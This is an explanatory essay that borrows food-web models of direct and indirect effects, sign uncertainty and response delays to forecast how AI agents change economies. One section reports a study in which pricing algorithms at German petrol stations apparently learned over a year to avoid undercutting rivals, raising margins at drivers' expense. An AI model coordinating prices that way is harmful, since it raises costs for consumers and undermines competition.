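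Leontief analysis uses the same arithmetic but makes narrower assumptions. Inputs are never negative, so every path adds to the total, and an indirect effect can never reverse a direct one. It also assumes that prices do not respond and that each industry keeps using its inputs in the same proportions. Agents that replace freelancers change those proportions, so a Leontief table from before the release would miss the agents' main effect.

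### When long paths fade

Long paths are usually weak, because multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a small number. Dodds and Nelson, in *Redefining the community* (2006), measured how quickly paths weaken in 20 groups of plants, rodents and insects, each with three to seven species. They listed every path that did not use the same species twice and multiplied the strengths of its links. In seven groups, the average strength fell reliably below a tenth of the average direct effect at three links, and in one group it did so at four. The other 12 groups were too small to tell.

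These lengths are probably too short. Dodds and Nelson rescaled the data so that the strongest link in each group had a strength of 1, which forces chains to weaken as they get longer, so they describe their results as minimum sizes. An average is also a poor guide to the total, because the number of chains grows very quickly with length. Seven species have 42 possible direct effects on one another but 5,040 possible chains of six links.

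Zelnik and colleagues deal with this by using the spectral radius of **A**, written *φ*, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the long run, each extra link multiplies the combined strength of the paths by about *φ*. If *φ* is below 1, long paths fade. They call the length at which paths become negligible the interaction horizon, which counts links, unlike a forecast horizon. For a threshold *ε*, it is

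log *ε* / log *φ*.

In the freelancer example, *φ* = √(*ab*) ≈ 0.32, so with a threshold of 1% the horizon is four links between residents. If *φ* were 0.9, the horizon would be about 44 links.

If *φ* is 1 or more, the sum over paths does not converge, even if the economy itself settles. For example, seven shops might all compete, with growth at any one shop having a direct effect of −0.3 on each of the others and −1 on itself. A single chain of six links has a strength of less than 0.001, yet *φ* is 1.8. If an agent starts sending extra customers to one shop, the running total over paths from that shop to a rival is −0.30 after one link, +0.15 after two, −0.69 after three and +0.81 after four, and the swings keep growing. The true net effect, calculated from the inverse, is −0.15.

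This economy is stable and the formula works, but tracing a few important paths does not explain the result. An analyst who stopped after two links, having followed only the obvious competitors and their competitors, would have wrongly predicted that the agent's favourite shop helps its rivals.

Zelnik and colleagues simulated 5,000 random communities and removed species from them one at a time. When *φ* was low, each removal mainly affected species that had interacted directly with the one removed. As *φ* increased, removals affected more distant species almost as strongly, and early changes predicted the final outcome less well. In an economy with a high *φ*, a study of only the trades that deal with agents could therefore miss much of the agents' effect.

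A forecaster can estimate *φ* without knowing every entry. If the links have no particular pattern, it is roughly

√( *p* (*S* − 1) *m* ),

where *S* is the number of actors, *p* is the connectance (the share of possible direct links that exist) and *m* is the average squared strength of those links. For 101 trades, each directly affecting a tenth of the others with a typical strength of 0.2, this gives 0.63. If the links were twice as strong, it would be 1.26, and tracing paths would no longer work.

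Patterns in the links can make *φ* very different from this estimate. In a supply chain where effects pass only from customer to supplier and never return, every path ends and *φ* is zero. Uniform competition, as among the seven shops, gives the largest possible *φ* for a given number of actors and average squared strength.

### How often the net effect reverses the direct one

The sign change in the freelancer example required a particular choice of *a*. To see how common such reversals are in real food webs, Montoya and colleagues calculated the net-effects matrix for nine of them, from an estuary in Scotland, a stream in England and seven soils. A predator's direct effect on its prey is always negative, but its net effect was positive in 40% of the feeding links, ranging from 22% to 46% across the nine webs.

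A predator that eats two competing species can benefit the weaker one overall. If it eats enough of the stronger competitor, the weaker one gains more from reduced competition than it loses to the predator. Similarly, agents that take customers from small bookshops could leave those shops better off by taking many more from a nearby chain store.

Reversals were more common where the direct effect was weak. In seven of the nine webs, species with few links tended to have larger net effects on the rest of the web than species with many. Montoya and colleagues think the many indirect effects of a well-connected species may cancel each other out. If the same pattern holds in an economy, an agent that serves a single specialised trade could have larger effects elsewhere, relative to its size, than one that deals a little with everyone. But the result comes from feeding links and may not hold for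 trade.

The 40% figure is a calculation, and nobody observed these reversals. The estuary calculation used a rule based on body size to set the strengths of the links, and the soil calculation used estimates of how strongly each group limits itself. The figure is also no guide to how often agents will help the people they compete with, because an economy has a different mix of positive and negative links.

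A test against a real invasion suggests that calculated reversals deserve particular caution. Aufderheide and colleagues applied the newcomer formula to Gatun Lake in Panama, where a predatory fish, the peacock bass, had already changed the food web. The formula gave the right direction of change for nine of the 12 groups of species. For example, it correctly predicted that several of the fish the bass ate would decline and that the prey of those fish would increase.

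All three errors involved counterintuitive effects. The formula predicted that two groups, one of them the black tern, would benefit indirectly from the bass, but both declined. It also predicted a decline in the blackbelt cichlid, a fish that increased instead. Someone who knew roughly who eats whom could have guessed most of the nine correct directions without a matrix. Aufderheide and colleagues think the errors probably came from estimating the matrix entries with simple rules about body size instead of measuring them in the lake.

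## Testing whether the predicted direction survives measurement error

Rough estimates of the matrix entries probably caused the wrong predictions for Gatun Lake, so a forecaster needs to know in advance which predicted directions would stay the same despite such errors. Ecologists call this kind of reliability "sign determinacy" and usually test it by repeating the calculation many times with different values in the matrix.

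### Redrawing the matrix

The test has five steps:

1. Give each interaction strength a range that reflects how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Draw a value at random from each range.
3. Discard the draw if it describes an unstable economy, because the formula means nothing there.
4. Calculate the net effects.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often each net effect is positive and how often it is negative.

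In the freelancer example, *a* measures how much more freelance work firms buy when they grow. Suppose the forecaster estimates it at 0.5 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Five draws might give these results:

| Value of *a* | Net effect on freelancers | Net effect on firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.23 | +0.55 |
| 0.58 | −0.06 | +0.59 |
| 0.83 | +0.12 | +0.62 |
| 0.95 | +0.21 | +0.64 |
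| 0.44 | −0.15 | +0.57 |

Firms gain in every draw, so an error in *a* would not reverse that forecast. Freelancers lose work only when *a* is below 0.67, which is 56% of the range, so the forecast that they will lose work holds in only 56% of cases, little better than a coin flip. With 1,000 draws, the sampling error of this percentage is about 1.6 points, so more draws would not help much.

The percentage also depends on how the forecaster draws the values. If every value from 0.25 to 1 is equally likely, two-thirds of the draws are above the estimate of 0.5. A forecaster who thinks the true value is as likely to be half the estimate as double it could instead draw values uniformly on a log scale. Freelancers then lose work in 71% of draws. If the agents' two direct effects and the strength of the firms' damping can also be wrong by up to a factor of two, the figure falls to 64%. A count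 of signs therefore means little unless the forecaster also reports the ranges and distributions used for the draws.

The test covers only errors in the strengths of the links. If the matrix leaves out an actor, every draw does too, so a direction that holds in 99% of draws can still be wrong. Drawing each value separately also assumes that the errors are unrelated, but a survey that overestimates hiring in one trade probably overestimates it in the others.

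### What the signs alone can settle

Some net effects have the same direction whatever the strengths of the links. Giordano and Altafini, in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, give a rule for recognising networks in which this is true of every net effect. The forecaster multiplies the signs of the links in each loop that passes through two or more actors. The signs determine the direction of every net effect if all these products are positive, every actor limits its own growth, and the system is stable.

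Freelancers and firms pass this test. The only loop between them runs from firms to freelancers and back, and both links are positive. A change that permanently helps one group and does nothing else, such as a tax cut for firms, must therefore end up helping both, however strong the links are. The direction is in doubt in the example because agents hurt freelancers and help firms at the same time.

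Most food webs fail the test because a predator harms its prey and the prey benefits the predator, so the loop between them has one minus and is negative. Economies will often fail for a similar reason once the forecaster gives the price its own row and column, since higher demand raises the price and a higher price lowers demand. Competition can also make an economy fail. Two rival shops form a positive loop with two minuses, but adding a third shop that competes with both creates loops with three minuses, which are negative.

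For networks that fail the first test, Giordano and Altafini offer a second, which requires the lowest and highest possible values for each uncertain link. The forecaster calculates the net effects for every combination of these extremes. If a net effect has the same sign in all of them, no combination of values within the ranges can reverse it. In the freelancer example, the extremes of *a* give −0.26 and +0.25, so the direction is not settled.

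This is a stricter test than random drawing, because a direction that would hold in 99% of draws can fail on one far-fetched combination. It also becomes slow as uncertain links are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations, from 1,024 for ten links to more than a billion for 30.

Predicted signs can also fall between settled and unsettled. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, grade how ambiguous a sign is by counting the feedback cycles that contribute to the net effect. Each cycle combines a route from the press to its target with the loops and self-limitation of the actors not on that route. The score is the number of cycles with the more common sign minus the number with the less common sign, divided by the total. Three positive cycles and one negative cycle give a score of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The agents' effect on freelancers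 has one cycle of each sign, so it scores zero.

Dambacher and colleagues tested the score on 18 models with five or ten variables. They gave the links random strengths between 0.01 and 1, drew 5,000 matrices under each of two assumptions about self-limitation, and analysed only the stable ones. When the score was above 0.5, the direction predicted from the signs alone was generally right more than 90% of the time. Below 0.5, accuracy fell quickly. The score needs no measurements, so a forecaster can use it to decide which predicted directions to examine further.

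### How little uncertainty it takes

Real food webs can have very low scores. In a model of Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, Dambacher and colleagues found that every score was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10.

The Narragansett Bay model came from a 1988 paper by the ecologist Peter Yodzis, which introduced the approach of redrawing the matrix. Yodzis found that the long-term outcomes of a press were highly indeterminate when the interaction strengths were known only to within a factor of ten. Someone who knew exactly which species ate which, and roughly how much, often could not tell whether a species would increase or decrease.

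Measurement error can make the predicted direction unreliable even in a small network. Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, tested simulated networks and networks based on field data. They found that with only about 25 pairwise interactions, reliable predictions already required very accurate estimates of interaction strengths. An economy with only six actors has 30 possible direct effects. On average, though, even poor estimates gave more reliable predictions than the signs of the interactions alone.

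Adding a single link to a network can make the predicted direction of some effects sensitive to measurement error. *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2017) compares two systems of four species. In the first, each species eats only the one below it, and no error in the strength of a link can change the direction of any net effect. In the second, the top predator also eats the species two steps below it. Reducing the extra prey's benefit to the predator from 0.045 to 0.005 reversed the direction of two of the 16 net effects.

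In an economy, the first system would correspond to a simple supply chain. The second would correspond to a chain in which a manufacturer starts selling directly to shoppers as well as through shops, which could happen if a shopping agent finds the manufacturer's own website. The comparison applies only to structure, since suppliers and customers usually help each other, while predators harm their prey.

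An effect's direction can be predictable even when its size is not. Koslicki and Novak found that directions were more predictable in the simple chain than in the system with the extra link, but sizes were less predictable. When they let the error in one link grow without limit, the net effects in the chain changed by an average of 3.5 times their original total size, compared with 1.6 times in the system with the extra link.

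### When more links make prediction easier

In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) found that larger simulated food webs were harder to predict, as in the earlier work, but that webs with more links among the same number of species were easier to predict. A whole economy may therefore not be as hopeless to predict as the earlier results suggest.

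The difference lay in how Iles and Novak chose the interaction strengths. Earlier studies had drawn them from the same distribution whatever the size of the web. Iles and Novak generated 5,000 food webs of up to 60 species and gave each species a body size, using measured ratios of predator to prey size. Body size then determined how fast the species grew, ate and used energy. They simulated each web until its populations settled, removed extinct species and calculated the interaction matrix from the remaining populations.

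They treated this matrix as the truth and then added errors. Each strength was equally likely to be too high or too low, and they varied the maximum error from a factor of one (no error) to a factor of ten. They redrew each matrix 1,000 times at each level of error and counted how many net effects kept their true sign.

In large webs with many links, most interactions were very weak and a few were strong. A predator with many kinds of prey takes only a little from each, so adding links weakens most of them. The total energy in a web is also divided unevenly, and more so when more species share it.

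This skewed pattern protects the predicted directions because an indirect effect is strong only if every link on its path is strong. Suppose a delivery firm can affect a bakery directly and through any of 30 other firms. If every link has a strength of 0.15, each two-link path has a strength of 0.0225. Thirty such paths with random signs typically add up to about 0.12, nearly enough to cancel the direct effect of 0.15.

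Now suppose that one link in 20 has a strength of 0.5 and all the others have a strength of 0.01. Both links are strong in only one path in 400. If the delivery firm's direct link to the bakery is strong, the 30 indirect paths usually add up to less than 0.02, which is too little to reverse the direct effect of 0.5 even if the forecaster has measured them badly. The direction remains doubtful where the direct link is weak, but the net effect is then usually small too.

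Iles and Novak kept the layout of a web fixed and swapped in strengths from other webs. Predictions improved when the new strengths came from larger webs with more links, which confirmed that the strengths themselves mattered. More links also help because more pairs of species then affect each other directly, and a direct effect often outweighs the indirect ones.

The same pattern explains why a few accurate measurements can greatly improve predictions. Iles and Novak repeated the test with exact values for the strongest 5% of links and errors of up to tenfold in the rest. The exact values helped a lot in big webs with many links, where those few links produced most of the response. In the 2011 study by Novak and colleagues, which did not have this pattern of strengths, exact values for even the strongest half of the links had not helped much.

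Large webs with few links were the exception, with predictions that were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Most pairs of species in such a web have no direct link, so the net effect between them is a sum of indirect paths, which often have opposite signs, with no direct effect to dominate them. This could be a serious limitation, because in field data larger food webs tend to have a smaller share of their possible links. Iles and Novak suggest that ecologists may have missed many weak links in the larger webs. If so, real webs are denser than they appear in the data and easier to predict.

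These results come from simulations, but evidence from nature offers some indirect support. Iles and Novak cite an analysis of experiments on 18 rocky shores, in which indirect effects accounted for 22% to 68% of the change in the community. Larger food webs had more indirect effects, but those effects did not have more influence on how species responded. One would expect this if interactions were more unevenly distributed in larger webs. Iles and Novak also point out that sea otters affect kelp in the same direction along a long stretch of coast, even though the interaction strengths must vary from place to place.

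The result is also relevant to how finely a forecaster should divide the economy. Dambacher and colleagues suggest merging weakly connected species with similar ones, which makes predictions more reliable but less detailed. Iles and Novak think that merging species and ignoring weak links may make predictions worse, because it removes the pattern that protects the predictions. They probably disagree because they assumed different link strengths; Dambacher and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between 0.01 and 1. A forecaster can run the test twice, once with bakeries and supermarkets in separate rows and once with them combined, and see whether the predicted directions agree.

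### Choosing what to measure

A forecaster who can afford only a few more surveys should spend the money where an error would do the most damage. In the freelancer example, the net effect on freelancers has the same sign as

(agents' effect on firms × *a*) − (agents' harm to freelancers × firms' damping).

The first product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the second is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If any one of the four numbers is wrong by a factor of more than 4/3 in the unfavourable direction, the sign of the net effect changes, so the forecaster should measure the least certain one. The strength *b*, which measures how much extra freelance work helps firms, is not in either product. It affects the size of the net effect but cannot change its sign while the economy is stable, so someone who only needs the direction would waste money surveying it.

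Larger networks need a more general method. Koslicki and Novak use a standard result from matrix algebra to calculate how an error in one link changes every net effect. Write **N** for the net-effects matrix and *I*<sub>i</sub> for the net effect of the agents on resident *i*. If the true effect of resident *l* on resident *k* differs from the estimate by *ε*, the true net effect on *i* is

*I*<sub>i</sub> + *ε* *N*<sub>ik</sub> *I*<sub>l</sub> / (1 − *ε* *N*<sub>lk</sub>).

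The numerator represents the path by which the agents change *l*, the error alters how much of that change reaches *k*, and *k* affects *i*. The denominator accounts for effects that return to *l* and repeat the cycle. For an error in *a*, the net effect on freelancers becomes approximately −0.11 + 0.64*ε* / (1 − 0.22*ε*), which reaches zero at *ε* = 0.17. This gives the turning point of 0.67 without drawing any random values. Repeating the calculation for every link shows where the smallest error would reverse the predicted direction.

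The formula deals with one error at a time. Aufderheide and colleagues instead rank whole species by how much it matters to know them well. They give each species two scores. Sensitivity is how strongly the species tends to respond when something else in the web changes, and influence is how strongly the rest of the web tends to respond when the species changes.

Both scores come from the modes of the Jacobian matrix **J**, which are the patterns in which the system returns to its steady state after a disturbance. Mode *k* has an eigenvalue *λ*<sub>k</sub>, which is closer to zero if the mode fades slowly. The number *v*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> describes how strongly species *i* moves in that mode, and *w*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> how strongly a push on species *i* sets it off. The scores are

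sensitivity of *i* = log( −Σ<sub>k</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>| / *λ*<sub>k</sub> )

influence of *i* = log( −Σ<sub>k</sub> |*w*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>| / *λ*<sub>k</sub> ).

Dividing by *λ*<sub>k</sub> gives the slow modes more weight, because a lasting push can move them further.

Calculating the scores requires the matrix that the forecaster is trying to improve. Aufderheide and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates, rank the species, measure the top one more precisely, rank them again, and repeat. In simulated webs of 50 species, measuring 20% of the species in this order gave predictions about as good as measuring 60% to 80% of them in random order.

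The saving may be smaller in practice. Each parameter in the simulations started with a typical error of only 10%, which precise measurement cut to 2%. With the tenfold errors in Iles and Novak's test, the first ranking could be badly wrong. Aufderheide and colleagues also scored how closely the whole set of predicted changes matched the true one, which is different from counting correct signs.

Before any ranking is possible, they recommend starting with large, long-lived predators that eat many kinds of prey. An economy has no top predators, but the advice about long-lived species may apply to trades that take years to adjust. The same permanent boost to annual growth will generally move such a trade further before its own limits stop it.

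For these species, the most valuable measurements were of how mortality and predation change as each species becomes more common. Koslicki and Novak likewise found that errors in self-limitation reversed more predictions than errors in the links between species, at least in their four-species system with the extra link. However, *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics* (Rockow, 2021) found that errors in self-limitation did the least harm in a simulated web of ten species. It is therefore worth checking how much a trade's own growth holds it back, which is easy to neglect when focusing on who deals with whom, but it may not matter most.

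Rockow's undergraduate thesis also tested what happens when a new species arrives, which is closer to a release of agents. Three new species, added one at a time, were expected to make the web harder to predict, but they generally made it easier. Removing species generally did too, so the original web may just have been unusually hard to predict. Rockow suggests that instability in the networks could be responsible.

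### Whether economic links are skewed too

A forecaster cannot assume that an economy has the pattern that made prediction possible in Iles and Novak's food webs. That pattern arose because body size governs how fast animals eat and grow, and firms have no equivalent rule. For example, a small payments company can process orders for thousands of shops, while a steelworks may sell to a handful of customers.

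There are still reasons to expect some skew. Firms differ enormously in size, and many depend heavily on a few customers while selling a little to many others. But the money passing along a link is a poor measure of its strength. A car factory might spend very little on a valve and still have to stop production without it, while a shop might buy most of its stock from a wholesaler it could replace within a day.

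Competition through a shared price reduces skew. If 50 similar sellers face the same price, each affects all the others about equally. As with the seven competing shops, many moderate links together can then matter more than any single one. Predicting which of these sellers will gain from an agent would probably be much harder than predicting what happens to a specialised supplier with one dominant customer.

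The reliability of the predicted direction also depends on how many of the possible links exist. Most firms trade with a tiny fraction of all other firms, so a matrix with a row for every firm would resemble the large, sparse webs in which predictions were close to chance. A matrix of industries has a much larger share of its possible links, but it can't be used to predict which firms will lose. Agents could also change the links. They would add many weak links if they compared every seller, or create some very strong ones if they all sent their orders to the same few sellers.

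Payment records or invoices could show which links exist. To measure their strength, researchers would need to see what happens to a firm's suppliers and customers when something unrelated to them, such as a fire, suddenly stops the firm from trading. As in a pulse experiment, the changes in the first few weeks come closest to the direct effect. Researchers would need many such events across different trades, with enough of them involving weak links to avoid the gap that Iles and Novak suspect in the ecological data.

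With these estimates, they could check what share of the total strength the top 5% of links hold, and whether that share rises as they include more trades. They could then repeat Iles and Novak's swap, keeping the economy's layout but giving every link the same strength. If the predicted directions became less reliable, the unevenness of the real strengths would have been keeping them reliable. A forecaster without such data can run the resampling test once with skewed strengths and once with equal ones, and rely only on the directions that hold in both.

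## Estimating when indirect effects arrive

The net-effects matrix describes an economy that has settled, but not how long settling takes. Until then, the measured effect can be larger or smaller than the forecast, or have the opposite sign, so a forecast with the right direction can still look wrong for the first year.

### Why direct effects usually show first

An indirect effect arrives only after the actor in the middle changes. An agent can take a freelancer's job on its first day, but it brings freelancers new work only after the firms it helps have grown and placed more orders. At first, as after a pulse, the direct effect grows in proportion to time, an effect through one intermediate actor grows with the square of time, and an effect through two grows with the cube, so longer paths start more slowly.

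In the freelancer example, let *a* be 0.8, so that freelancers eventually gain 0.10% for each unit of agents. Suppose the rates in the table apply per quarter instead of per year, which makes the effects arrive sooner without changing their eventual size. After one month, the direct effect has cut freelance work by about 0.13%, and the path through firms has added back only about 0.03%.

Solving the growth equations for every date gives the whole course of events. With *t* in quarters, the percentage change in freelance work is

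0.095 − 0.667*e*<sup>−0.6*t*</sup> + 0.571*e*<sup>−1.4*t*</sup>.

The constant 0.095 is the net effect, and the terms containing *e* fade as the economy settles.

| Quarters since release | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers (%) | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Firms (%) | +0.23 | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.56 | +0.59 | +0.61 | +0.62 | +0.62 |

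Freelance work falls to about −0.13 near 0.9 quarters, crosses zero at about 3.1 quarters and settles at +0.10. A study that stopped after two quarters would measure that period correctly but wrongly suggest that agents reduce freelance work in the long run.

An early result has the opposite sign from the lasting one only if slower effects oppose the direct effect and eventually outweigh it. Firms gain from the first day and keep gaining. If *a* is 0.5, freelancers lose both early and late, but their largest loss (−0.18) is about two-thirds larger than their lasting loss (−0.11).

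Interaction modifications, such as the hawk's effect on the seed, arrive sooner because they don't require an intermediate population to grow or shrink first. In an economy, prices and expectations can transmit an effect just as quickly.

### What makes the wait longer

If firms adjust at a quarter of the speed, perhaps because they set their budgets once a year, every number in the firms' row of the table is a quarter of what it was. The net effect on freelancers is still +0.10, but their work now falls to −0.24 and takes 9.1 quarters to return to its starting level. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every net effect and still disagree by more than a year about when freelancers' work recovers.

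A rough formula for the date on which the sign changes is

*T* ≈ (1/*r*) ln(*C*/*I*),

where *r* is the rate at which the slowest temporary effect fades, *C* is that effect's initial size and *I* is the size of the net effect. In the original example this gives ln(0.667/0.095)/0.6, or about 3.2 quarters, close to the exact answer of 3.1.

In the formula, a small net effect also lengthens the wait before the sign changes. If *a* is 0.7, the net effect on freelancers is only +0.02, and the sign takes 5.1 quarters to change even though every actor adjusts as fast as in the original example. The sign of a net effect close to zero is therefore the easiest to get wrong in a calculation and takes the longest to emerge.

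### Delays on shores, in lakes and in deserts

Yodzis, who introduced the method of redrawing the matrix, also warned that a press has to run for a long time before its outcome is a good guide to the long-term effect. His rule of thumb was at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey species (Attayde and Hansson, 2001, *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*).

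They acknowledge that their own experiment was too short by this standard. They put three small perch into each of four lake enclosures, left four others without fish, and took samples after 14 and 28 days. They counted the direction of an effect as clear if it had at least a 90% probability. For zooplankton, the direction was unclear in 90% of the groups after 14 days and in 40% after 28. For algae, which reproduce much faster, it was unclear in 81% of the groups both times.

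More time did not always make the answer clearer. After 14 days the fish seemed certain to be helping *Pandorina*, a green alga, but after 28 days the probability that they were helping it was only 37%. These percentages are rough because the experiment was small and some of the zooplankton groups overlapped.

Evidence from seashores is more encouraging. *Detection of direct versus indirect effects* (Menge 1997) surveyed experiments on intertidal shores to see whether ecologists had stopped too soon to detect indirect effects. Contrary to expectation, indirect effects appeared at the same time as direct ones or shortly afterwards. Most effects of both kinds became statistically significant within the first 20% to 40% of an experiment. After the last indirect effect appeared, nothing further changed for roughly 20% to 60% of the experiment's length.

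Longer experiments did not find more indirect effects per species or more of the longer chains of effects, which suggests that the researchers had usually waited long enough. But these figures are shares of experiments that varied greatly in length, so nobody can convert them into a number of months for an economy.

A period without change is also weaker evidence than it seems that an effect has settled. In the freelancer example, readings after two, three and four months would be −0.13, −0.13 and −0.12, which look like a settled loss even though freelance work is just around its lowest point.

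A desert experiment shows how an early response can mislead. In 1973, ecologists fenced rodents out of two plots near Tucson, Arizona, and compared them with plots where the rodents remained. Rodents and ants there both eat seeds, so one would expect the ants to benefit. *Granivory in a Desert Ecosystem* (Davidson, Inouye and Brown, 1984) reports that ant colonies increased at first, relative to the other plots, but declined from about the second year.

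The likely reason is that rodents prefer large seeds. Without rodents, large-seeded plants multiplied and crowded out the small-seeded plants that feed the ants. By 1980, plots with ants but no rodents had about twice as many large-seeded plants as the untouched plots, and about a ninth as many small-seeded ones. The rodents had competed with the ants for seeds, but they had also indirectly protected the ants' food supply.

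When the researchers removed ants instead, rodents increased and stayed more numerous, because the extra small-seeded plants were too weak to displace the large-seeded ones. Early results were thus a good guide to the lasting effect of removing ants, but not to that of removing rodents.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern because each treatment had only two plots. The ants began to decline several years before anyone detected a fall in small-seeded plants. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a shortage affects ants early because they do not dig up buried seeds. The ant counts ended in 1977, so they do not show the level at which the population settled.

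Ecologists began a larger experiment of this kind near Portal, Arizona, in 1977 and have continued it for decades. In one treatment, they removed kangaroo rats, large rodents that strongly influence the rest of the community. For almost 20 years, the remaining rodents did not make up for their absence. Ernest and Brown (2001), in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization*, attribute the eventual compensation to a species that arrived from outside.

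No one could have predicted that date by studying how fast the original residents responded. The equivalent in an economy would be a new kind of firm that opens years after a release to serve customers the old firms had abandoned, and a matrix of the firms that existed at the start would have no row for it.

Data from Portal also support the idea that effects take longer to arrive when they pass through more links. *Long-term insights into the influence of precipitation on community dynamics*, which uses 28 years of data, found that rodents higher in the food chain responded later to rainfall.

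### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Markets can have long delays too. AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effect on the stations' margins, meaning what is left of the pump price after wholesale costs and taxes.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from prices between 2016 and 2018. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. Stations that choose the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers used the software's spread among other stations of the same brand to isolate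 its effect.

In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. The published article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

The 2021 paper also estimated when the increase arrived.

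| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7–12 months | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | 1.8 |

Only the last estimate is significant at the 95% level, and it is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how long it took.

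Assad and colleagues think the algorithms needed the time to learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. If the algorithms had just been bad at competing, margins should have started high and then fallen. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, by 6 percentage points in the first six months and 23 points after a year. They did not become more likely to match price increases.

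So the change in behaviour was detectable before the change in margins. Some of the change in behaviour may come from the study's method, which used a faster reaction to rivals as one of the signs that a station was a user. But the method would not explain why only the reaction to price cuts became more common.

A forecaster could have missed the effect on drivers. A six-month study of towns where both stations used the software would have found little, and a study of towns where only one station used it would have found nothing, however long it lasted. The observation period has to start when enough competitors have adopted the software, which may be long after its first release.

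Competitors may also give up on the software before then. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, let participants choose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm and allowed some to override it. It found only limited evidence that algorithms helped sellers keep prices high. People repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it.

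The direction of the German result does not hold everywhere either. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao on nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches repeated over time. Prices were lower in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options.

Software from 2017 is also a poor guide to how quickly today's agents will have such effects. An agent that starts out knowing a lot about markets might not need a year to learn that competitors respond to price cuts with their own.

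### Choosing how long to watch

The observation period should depend on the slowest links that could change the answer. A forecaster can write down how long each link takes on the paths between the agents and the people in question. The times in this table are invented.

| Link | What to look up | Quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Time from a firm's decision to grow until new work begins | 1 |
| Training | Length of courses, including the wait for a place | 3 |
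| Contracts | Time left on existing contracts | 0–4 |
| Entry of firms | Time from spotting an opportunity to opening | 6 |
| Law | Time from a proposal until the rule applies | 8 or more |

The delays along a path add up. If agents save firms money, but the firms must wait for a contract to expire and then organise the work before they can spend the savings on freelancers, the path takes up to five quarters. A path through new firms, which must open before they can hire, takes seven quarters.

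Contracts need special care because they delay an effect completely until they expire. If one-year contracts expire evenly through the year, half of them come up for renewal within six months. If they all expire on 31 December, a study from January to November will detect none of the effect.

Slow information can also delay an indirect effect. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated pricing algorithms that receive information about changes late. In one treatment, a fall in the cost of providing AI led on average to a smaller fall in its price. This simulated result may not apply to real AI companies, but it is a reason to check whether a delayed effect will ever arrive in full.

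A slow path matters only if it is strong enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the faster paths add up to +0.10 for freelancers, and the forecaster needs to know only whether the total effect is positive or negative. If new firms could change the total by at most 0.02, the study can end before those firms open. If they could change it by 0.15, the study has to continue until they have opened and hired.

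The adjustment speeds are uncertain too, so the forecaster should redraw them at random along with the interaction strengths and record when the sign settles in each draw. If firms in the example are known only to adjust at between 25% and 100% of their original speed, the sign settles after 3.1 to 9.1 quarters, so a cautious plan would run for at least ten quarters.

When there is no matrix to calculate with, a reasonable minimum wait is twice the slowest adjustment time, by analogy with Yodzis's rule. This would be just long enough in the examples that settle at +0.10 and too short in the one that settles at +0.02. It also helps to measure repeatedly, for instance after 2, 12 and 26 weeks in a simulated town, because a single reading cannot show whether an effect is growing or fading.

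### Too early to see the effect, too late for the model

The longer we wait, the more out of date the model behind the forecast becomes. At Portal, rainfall's influence on plants and rodents increased over the 28 years, partly because the mix of species had changed. A model that described the first decade well would have become less accurate as the system changed.

A new law can make a model out of date as soon as it takes effect. By early 2026, German petrol stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, according to ZEW (2026), an economic research institute in Mannheim. A new law on fuel pricing took effect that April, so a model fitted to prices from 2016 to 2018 describes a market whose rules have since changed.

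ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) estimates that the law raised petrol margins by about six cents a litre, based on data from around 15,000 stations for two weeks before and two weeks after it took effect. That is long enough to measure how stations first reacted, but probably too short to show whether drivers will change when they fill up or whether competition will bring margins down again.

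A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when the slowest important path will have had its effect and when the model will stop being reliable. The model can stop being reliable because it reaches its forecast horizon, or because a new law, a new version of the agents or a much larger number of them changes the direct effects. An observation can test the predicted net effect only if it is made between these two dates.

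In the freelancer example, suppose the model is reliable for five quarters. The effect turns positive at 3.1 quarters and reaches +0.06 by five, which leaves a little under two quarters to observe the gain. If firms adjust at one-fourth of the speed, the effect doesn't turn positive until 9.1 quarters, so the forecast might be right, but nobody could confirm it while the model was still reliable.

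The forecaster can then look for places where the change happened earlier. Moore, Carlson and colleagues did this with an invading crayfish. In their experiment, crayfish sped up the breakdown of dead leaves in the water, but they found no significant difference in breakdown between sites with and without crayfish. They suggest that crayfish gradually replace the native insects that eat the same leaves, so total breakdown changes little in the long run.

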